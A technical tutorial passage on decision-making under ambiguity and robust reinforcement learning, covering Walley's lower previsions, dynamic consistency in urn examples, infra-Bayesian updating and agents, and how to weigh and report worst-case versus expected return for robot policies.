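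Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, derives the same quantity from prices. A lower prevision is the highest price a person would pay for an uncertain reward, and an upper prevision is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Bayesian theory requires the two prices to be equal, but Walley objects that someone with little information has no basis for a single price.

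In one of Walley's examples, a football fan judges only that a home win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The probabilities of a win, draw and loss could be (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or any mixture of these. A ticket that pays 1 for a win is worth at least 1/3. A gamble that gains 1 for a win and loses 1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0. Walley (1999) calculates in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that this lower expectation falls to −1/6 if the fan records only the highest and lowest probability of each result. The separate intervals omit the judgment that a win is at least as likely as a draw, much as separate intervals in a robust MDP omit the links between states.

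Walley prefers one action to another only if the difference between their rewards has a positive lower prevision. The path's expected reward minus the road's is 4 − 100p, where p is the slip rate, so it falls from 3 at a slip rate of 1 per cent to −2 at 6 per cent. Because the sign changes over this range, neither route is preferred and Walley would accept either, while maximin selects the road. A tester can therefore report a lower expectation without committing the operator to maximin.

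### When new information reverses a plan

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) show how taking the minimum over a set of priors can conflict with learning. In their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. The number of red balls ranges from 30 to 50 across the priors. Someone draws a ball and tells the player only whether it is yellow. If it is, the player receives 1. Otherwise, the player bets on black or red and receives 1 for a correct bet.

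A plan for this game is a policy, and each composition of the urn is an environment.

| | 30 red, 50 yellow | 50 red, 30 yellow | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw: plan to bet on black | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Before the draw: plan to bet on red | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| After hearing "not yellow": bet on black | 0.571 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| After hearing "not yellow": bet on red | 0.429 | 0.556 | 0.429 |

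Before the draw, red is the better plan because red and yellow balls always total 80. Suppose the player then hears "not yellow", applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and takes the minimum again. Black looks better, by 0.444 to 0.429, so the player switches to black. A player who always switches this way earns only 0.583 in the worst environment, compared with 0.667 for staying with red.

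Dynamic consistency requires a plan that was best beforehand to remain best when the player carries it out. With a single prior, Bayes' rule ensures this. A plan's expected value is then the sum of the contributions from each branch, so the best choice in one branch doesn't depend on the others. With a set of priors, the worst-case value is the minimum of that sum, which can be higher than the sum of the branches' separate minimums, so the best choice in one branch can depend on the others.

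Taking a new minimum after the signal is like letting an adversary choose the urn again. If the adversary had this freedom from the start, it could set the chance of yellow to 30 in 120 and then the chance of red among the other balls to 30 in 70. The red plan would earn 0.571 and the black plan 0.583, so black would be best at both stages and no reversal would occur. But those probabilities would require about 51 black balls, and the player knows there are 40. Rectangular sets already contain all such combinations, which is why a stage-by-stage calculation is consistent for them.

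The reversal doesn't affect the worst-case return of a policy whose rules are fixed in advance. But if an agent replans during a run, the tester has to evaluate what it will actually do, which here is to bet on black.

Other updating rules avoid some reversals. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps only the priors that made the news most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable with 50 red balls, so the player sticks with red. But if yellow paid nothing, black would be the better plan beforehand, at 0.333 against 0.25 for red, yet the rule would still switch the player to red.

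Hanany and Klibanoff apply Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, chosen according to the problem. In the original game, they keep the priors under which a non-yellow ball is black with probability between 4/9 and 1/2. If yellow pays nothing, they keep those between 1/2 and 4/7. The player then follows the best plan in both games.

Their rule gives up consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a choice. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports an experiment with a similar urn. Most people who were neutral towards ambiguity satisfied both principles, while most of those who disliked it violated at least one. Hill (2020) argues that there is no real conflict because the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency incorrectly.

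### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism combines lower expectations with reinforcement learning. Diffractor and Vanessa developed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) for agents that can't model their world exactly, for instance because the world contains the agent itself and other agents just as complex. Such an agent can still learn some regularities and treat everything else as Knightian uncertainty.

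In the finite case, the agent replaces each probability distribution μ with an evaluator (λμ, b), where λ is a scale and b an offset, both at least 0. The evaluator gives a return f the value

λE_μ[f] + b,

and the agent takes the lowest value over all its evaluators. With λ = 1 and b = 0 throughout, this is the ordinary lower expectation.

Let L equal 1 for histories that fit a new observation and 0 for the rest. The update is

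(λμ, b) → ( λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g] ),

where g is the return over the whole history. The first part keeps the probability of the surviving branches without scaling it back up to 1. The second adds the expected return from the ruled-out branches to the offset.

In the urn game, "not yellow" rules out the branch that pays 1 for certain.

| | 30 red, 50 yellow | 50 red, 30 yellow | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
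| Remaining probability | 0.583 | 0.750 | |
| Offset | 0.417 | 0.250 | |
| Bet on black | 0.583 × 0.571 + 0.417 = 0.750 | 0.750 × 0.444 + 0.250 = 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Bet on red | 0.583 × 0.429 + 0.417 = 0.667 | 0.750 × 0.556 + 0.250 = 0.667 | 0.667 |

These are the same values as before the draw, so the agent still bets on red. A final step rescales them so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.444 for black and 0.556 for red, so red still ranks higher. If yellow paid nothing, both offsets would be 0 and the agent would bet on black, again as planned.

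An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows that the scale alone isn't enough. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" gives the highest worst-case return of any deterministic policy, 0.5.

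Heads is equally likely in both environments, so the scale after seeing heads is the same in each. Without an offset, either answer could earn nothing, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. In the worst case, saying "heads" is then worth 0.25 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5, so the agent keeps to its policy and says "tails".

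The framework also lets an agent average evaluators over the uncertainties whose probabilities it trusts and take the minimum over the rest. If only one evaluator remains, the update is the same as Bayes' rule.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. All their tasks are stateless, so an action affects the immediate reward but not the agent's later situation. Most are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability. As a check, they ran their agent with a single evaluator on four ordinary bandits, and its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

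Suppose a bandit has two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial process can change both probabilities within these ranges before every pull, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

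Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believes arm 1 is better is guaranteed only 0.3. Its regret, meaning its shortfall from the best choice, can reach 0.5 per pull, when arm 1 pays 0.3 and arm 2 pays 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 per pull. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in this test therefore depends on comparing it with a Bayesian agent that has a bad prior.

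In a two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets fit a 1 per cent chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The 0.7 arm then averages −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of it adds 9.6 to the regret.

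The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The two Bayesian agents have a prior probability for a risky world. The greedy one picks the arm with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a possible world at random from its current beliefs and acting as if that world were real.

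| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
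| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent matched the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Bayesian agents whose priors gave risky worlds a low probability had more than 60 times the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret.

When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent did far worse than the Bayesians. Each wrong pull in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so its median regret of 39.6 means that it chose the worse arm 99 times in 100. The Bayesians' low 95th percentiles in these rows can be misleading, because only 1 per cent of worlds were risky and the 95th percentile can exclude them. In a risky world, the same greedy agent has a regret of about 600.

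The infra-Bayesian agent's highest median regret across the two settings was therefore about 40, compared with about 600 for the Bayesians with a 1 per cent prior. But a Bayesian doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. Once it knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects 0.7 − 10q from that arm and 0.3 from the other, where q is the probability it assigns to the world being risky. It therefore avoids the trap whenever q is above 4 per cent.

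**Newcomb's problem.** A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns $10α on average and taking both earns $(11 − 10α). Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, it earns $9 on average, while taking both earns $2.

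The infra-Bayesian agent chose the better policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues contrast this with causal decision theory, which recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in them. The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to handle. It succeeded because it evaluated whole policies and took into account that the prediction depends on the policy. An ordinary expected-value calculation that does the same gives the same answer. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends one box, though Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

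The paper's title is broader than these results. In the experiments, the agent had lower worst-case regret than Bayesian agents with badly mistaken priors, but only in small bandit problems. The experiments include no task with states and no comparison with robust MDP methods, which would also choose arm 2 in the first bandit. Aryal and colleagues call their agent a proof of concept and note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of steps.

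### The case for a single prior

Many Bayesians reject the idea that limited evidence rules out a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the modern Bayesian view, held that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at some price should be happy to sell it at that price. Each bet then has one fair price, which gives one probability.

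A single prior also makes updating simple. A player who thinks 30 and 50 red balls are equally likely values both plans in the urn game at 0.667 beforehand, and both bets at 0.5 after hearing "not yellow". The player never has a reason to regret the plan and can ignore the value of a branch that has been ruled out.

Using a set of distributions still requires judgement, because someone has to choose its limits. If the lowest payout probability for arm 1 in the first bandit were 0.45 instead of 0.3, maximin would switch from arm 2 to arm 1. A Bayesian can instead average over all the models that seem plausible, so a small change in the limits usually has only a small effect.

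Walley answers that the average can depend on numbers nobody can justify. In the football example, one popular method is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most evenly spread one that fits the fan's judgements. This gives each result a probability of 1/3, the same as if the fan knew nothing about the game.

Some models lie between the two positions, such as the smooth ambiguity model, which puts weights on the distributions but lowers an option's value if its expected utility varies between them. This model also has the updating problem. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that it needs a condition similar to rectangularity to satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism.

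For a fixed policy, a Bayesian can accept the worst-case return as a bound without accepting maximin. If a prior gives each environment Pᵢ in the set a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, then

Σ wᵢR(π, Pᵢ) ≥ min R(π, Pᵢ).

The icy path therefore has an expected return of at least 4 under any prior that only allows slip rates from 1 to 6 per cent. It beats the road exactly when the prior's average slip rate is below 4 per cent, so two people with different priors only need to agree on whether the average is below 4 per cent.

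## Judging a policy by worst-case and expected return together

Expected return and worst-case return can rank two policies in opposite orders, as they did for the machine running fast or slow. This can happen whether expected return is computed in the nominal model or averaged over several environments. When the rankings differ, whoever chooses the policy has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

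Suppose an operator has two policies and considers three environments equally likely.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average | Worst-case return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.33 | 2 | 1 |
| Policy B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 6 |

Regret is how much lower a policy's return is than the best policy's return in the same environment, where the best policy here is the better of A and B. B has the higher worst-case return, while A has the higher average return and the smaller maximum regret.

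### Ways to combine the two numbers

The option with the fewest assumptions, only that higher expected and worst-case returns are better, is to plot each policy as a point with one return on each axis. The operator can then discard any policy that another one beats on both. A and B both remain, and the operator still has to choose among the remaining policies.

An operator can also require a minimum worst-case return and pick the policy with the highest average among those that meet it, as Coraluppi and Marcus did with costs. The operator would pick A with a minimum of 2 and B with a minimum of 2.5. Under this rule, a higher average can't make up for missing the minimum, and a policy gets no credit for exceeding it.

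Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call a version of this problem "beyond worst-case synthesis". They require every possible run to meet a minimum, which limits the worst outcome. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) also considers weaker guarantees that need to hold only with probability 1 or some lower stated probability. For example, a robot that tosses a coin until it gets heads will finish with probability 1, but an endless sequence of tails is still possible.

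Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train policies for the highest expected return subject to a minimum worst-case return. In another version, they limit the gap between expected and worst-case return to a fraction of the expected return. Limiting the gap can favour a policy that is worse on both measures. With a limit of 20 per cent, a policy with an expected return of 100 and a worst-case return of 70 fails, while one with returns of 50 and 45 passes.

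A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between the two numbers:

(1 − w) × (expected return) + w × (worst-case return).

Policy B scores higher than policy A only if w is above about 0.79. At that weight, one point of worst-case return counts as much as 3.67 points of average return. The weighted sum is also the policy's lowest expected return over a contamination set, in which an adversary picks the environment with probability w and it is drawn at random otherwise.

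Some policies that are good compromises never get the highest score under a weighted sum of expected and worst-case return. Suppose three policies have expected returns of 20, 14 and 10 and worst-case returns of 0, 5 and 10, respectively. No value of the weight w gives the second policy the highest score, but it has the highest expected return among the policies with a worst-case return of at least 5, so setting that minimum selects it.

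A lower confidence bound subtracts a penalty for variability:

(average return) − α × (spread of returns).

In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) recommend considering worst-case and expected return together when a policy's returns vary by chance from run to run. They imagine two robot cooks with the same expected return. One makes a superb breakfast 85 per cent of the time and burns the eggs on the other days, while the other makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. The user chooses the parameter α according to how much average return they would give up for consistency.

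In one test on the simulated robot Ant with random starting positions, a standard algorithm averaged a return of 7,269, and a method trained partly for consistency averaged 5,156. When the score also penalized spread, with a weight of α = 2,000, the second method scored higher, at 4,865 against 3,646. But at that weight, reducing the spread by one point is worth giving up 2,000 points of average return.

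Flageat and colleagues measure spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between a return and the median return. They chose it because a few outliers barely affect it, but outliers may matter most for safety. If every good breakfast is worth 100 and every burnt one 0, most returns equal the median, so the deviation and the penalty are both zero, whatever the value of α. The standard deviation is about 36, so a penalty based on it would reflect the burnt breakfasts.

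You, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the user decide how much extra weight to give the environments where a policy does badly. They rank the environments by the policy's expected return and multiply each one's probability by

W(x) = (k + 1)(1 − x)ᵏ,

where the rank x runs from 0 for the worst environment to 1 for the best. At k = 0 the score is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the worst-case return. At k = 1 the three environments in the example get weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from worst to best, so A scores 5.56 and B scores 3.44. B overtakes A at about k = 3.8.

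Unlike worst-case return, the score requires a probability distribution over environments. You et al. also propose a training method that estimates the score from the environments the agent encounters, without knowing the distribution. Their worst-case tests used k = 21, which puts about 90 per cent of the weight on the worst tenth, so the results are closer to CVaR than to a minimum. On the hopping robot, their method scored 824 and four others scored between 442 and 678, but the standard deviation of their method's score across six training runs was 583.

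### How far the two numbers diverge

In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Curi, Bogunovic and Krause compared RH-UCRL, which trains a policy against an adversary, with H-UCRL, a similar method without one. They used six simulated robots and five runs per method. To estimate the worst-case return, they froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. The adversary pushed on the robot's body in some tests and interfered with its actions in others. When the adversary interfered with actions, H-UCRL had a good average return but what they call an "extreme drop" in worst-case performance.

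Training against an adversary did not always make a policy robust. In the tests where the adversary pushed on a balanced pole, two methods learned to keep the pole up during adversarial training but failed against a new adversary. Only RH-UCRL's policy was robust. It also matched or beat H-UCRL on both worst-case and average return in most of these tests, so improving the worst case doesn't always lower average return.

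Andam and colleagues' September 2026 study reports both worst-case and expected return for eight training methods. The attackers distort the robot's observations by a limited amount at every step. For each task, the table lists the policy with the highest return without an attack, then the policy with the highest return under the most damaging type of attack.

| Task | Training method | Return without attack | Lowest return under attack |
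|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,487 |

No policy came first on both measures in any task. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot has to walk, the policy with the highest return without an attack had the lowest return of all eight under attack. The RaC-Radial policy's return was 13 per cent lower than that policy's without an attack and 25 times as high under attack.

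Each policy faced 2,328 attackers, for 1,000 episodes per attacker. This search was much larger than those in earlier studies, but a stronger attack could still exist. The attacked returns are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. A policy that fell over in a fifth of the episodes could therefore have the same attacked return as one that never fell.

A policy can also miss the target it was trained to meet. The Hopper policy in the last row was trained with a permitted gap of 20 per cent, but its return fell by 43 per cent under attack. The training method approximates the gap, so the finished policy isn't guaranteed to stay within the limit.

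In small models, researchers can compare returns without relying on a search. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calculates the worst-case long-run average reward of policies planned for the nominal model. In three test models, these policies earned −2, −1 and 0.1 per step in the worst case, while the best achievable worst-case rewards were 0, −0.075 and 0.4.

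Some studies compute expected and worst-case return over different sets of conditions. *UACER* (2025) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) average the return over a range of masses and friction values with no adversary present, then train an adversary against the finished policy and report the return against it. The difference between the two figures comes partly from taking a worst case and partly from changing the type of disturbance, so it doesn't measure how much the policy's performance varies within either set.

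### Is worst-case return too conservative?

The usual objection is that a policy chosen for its worst case may do badly almost everywhere else. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) make this objection in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, and You and colleagues add that worst cases such as power failures are usually extremely rare. Policy B illustrates the objection, since it earns 6 less than A in two environments and 1 more in the third.

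Rigter and colleagues note that some of this pessimism comes from treating linked parameters as independent. A more accurate uncertainty set would remove that part, but the objection still applies to A and B, whose returns are exact.

The main reply is that some harm can't be undone. An average lets gains in one environment make up for losses in another. That is reasonable for a company with robots in many parks, where profits in one can pay for repairs in another. It is less reasonable for an operator with one robot in one park, especially if a failure could kill someone, because later deliveries can't make up for a death.

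Suppose policy A earned −100 in environment 3 instead of 2. If that environment has probability p, A's expected return is 10 − 110p and B's is 4 − p, so A's is higher whenever p is below about 5.5 per cent. An operator who can't tell whether p is 1 per cent or 10 per cent can't rank the policies by expected return. But the operator can still compare their worst-case returns, which are −100 for A and 3 for B, to see how much worse the outcome could be with A.

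The reply is weak with the original numbers. B halves the average return to raise the worst-case return from 2 to 3, which is a small gain unless a return of 2 means serious harm that a return of 3 avoids. Running the machine slowly was a better trade-off, since it lowered the return in the nominal model by 0.79 and raised the worst-case return by 2.35. Extra caution can also be counterproductive. For example, too much risk aversion in training lowered the certified bounds.

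Sometimes the operator doesn't have to commit to one policy in advance. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where people learn which environment is real shortly before the run, such as when a rescue team surveys a disaster area before going in. The team can prepare several policies and pick one after the survey. An operator who prepares both A and B would earn 10, 10 and 3. In the study's benchmarks, adding a second policy gave the largest reduction in regret, often to near zero.

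### Regret as a safety measure

The largest regret of a policy π over a set 𝒫 is

max [ (best possible return in P) − R(π, P) ], taken over all P in 𝒫.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) credits minimising the largest regret to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. If a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ in any environment in the set. Regret therefore helps distinguish a bad policy from a hard environment. For example, where policy A returns 2, no available policy returns more than 3.

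For a fixed policy and a short list of environments, the calculation is simple: the analyst solves each environment for its best possible return and subtracts the policy's own. Rigter and colleagues show that regret also builds up step by step. In terms of reward, it obeys

reg(s) = Σ π(s, a) [ gap(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) reg(s′) ],

where gap(s, a) is the expected return an agent loses by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the uncertainties are linked, letting an adversary choose separately at every step can overstate the largest regret. Finding the policy with the smallest largest regret is harder. Lutz and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for policies that take one fixed action in each state.

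Regret has a serious weakness as a safety measure because it measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible return rather than how much harm it does. A policy that has a return of 4 where 10 was possible has a regret of 6, and so does one that has a return of −50 where −44 was possible. If every policy destroys the robot in some environment, they can all have zero regret there.

A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are available. Suppose a new policy C earns 0, 0 and 9 in the three environments. A's largest regret rises from 1 to 7 while B's stays at 6, so B now ranks above A although neither policy has changed. Their worst-case returns are still 2 and 3. Regret helps in deciding whether to look for a better policy, but a limit on harm has to be based on what the policy itself does.

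### When one environment ruins every policy

Suppose the set also contains a fourth environment, a flood, in which A and B both earn −50. Both then have a worst-case return of −50, the same as a policy that earns −50 in all four environments. An operator comparing only worst-case returns would have no reason to prefer A or B to that policy. A's largest regret is still 1 and B's is still 6, because no policy can earn more than −50 in the flood.

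A tester can report the flood separately and give the lowest return over the other environments, which is again 2 for A and 3 for B. But the −50 should stay in the report, because it may be a reason not to deploy the robot. Leaving the robot in the shop is also a policy, and if it earns 0 in every environment, its worst-case return is higher than A's or B's.

### Harms that the number can't register

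Worst-case return includes only the harms that the reward function penalises. If the delivery robot loses points for breaking itself but not for knocking over pedestrians, a policy that races through a crowd can have a high worst-case return. Testing it at more slip rates won't reveal the problem. Worst-case return also excludes accidents that occur only in environments outside the set, such as a fall into a pond that the designers forgot to model.

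One partial remedy is to treat the reward as uncertain too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) calculates the worst-case return of policies trained on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, given an assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return rose as the assumed correlation rose. The result therefore depends on a correlation that is hard to estimate if nobody can measure the true reward. Some of the study's results also leave out state-action pairs that were never sampled. In one small task, the researchers could identify and include those pairs.

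Another remedy is a separate constraint. The designers define a cost cₜ for the harm done at step t and require

E[ c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d in every environment in the set,

where d is the largest acceptable expected harm. If the harm were only a penalty in the reward, a policy could make up for it elsewhere. With a penalty of 50 for an injury, for instance, an action that causes one but saves time worth 60 raises the return. A separate limit rules out this kind of trade.

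The RobustRLlib benchmark shows how much a performance score can leave out. Chen and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to open a drawer under fourteen conditions outside its training range. Two policies had the same success rate of 99.6 per cent. One stayed within its budget for joint strain in 84 per cent of episodes, while the other exceeded its budget in every episode.

A constraint covers only the harms that someone has thought to define. A limit on expected cost permits rare but severe harm as long as most runs cause none. The 84 per cent combines all fourteen conditions, so the share may be lower in the worst condition.

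### What to report with the number

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to report worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks. A reader can interpret a worst-case return only if the report also gives the following information.

- **The set.** This means the uncertain quantities, their ranges, the reason for those ranges and whether the environment can change during a run. Chen and colleagues describe each disturbance by where it enters, what it alters, how it arises, its size, how often it changes and the random seed. The report should also say what the reward function penalises.
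- **The sense of "worst case".** The figure may be the lowest expected return over the set, the lowest return in a single run or an average over the worst tenth of runs.
- **The method.** The analyst may have calculated the minimum exactly, searched for it or proved a bound.
- **The direction of error.** The report should say whether the figure is more likely to be too high, as after a search, or too low, as with an enlarged set.
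- **The number of runs.** This includes the number of environments tested, the episodes in each and the number of separately trained policies. The report should also say whether the final figure comes from fresh episodes and whether it leaves out any of them.

For a simulated delivery robot, a complete entry might read: "We evaluated one trained policy, which has an expected return of 900 in the nominal model. The lowest expected return we found was 640, when we varied mass from 8 to 12 kilograms and friction from 0.3 to 0.8 between runs and kept both fixed during each run. We tested 100 settings with 30 episodes each, then ran 1,000 fresh episodes at the worst setting (standard error 3). The true minimum may be lower. The reward penalises falls but not collisions with people."
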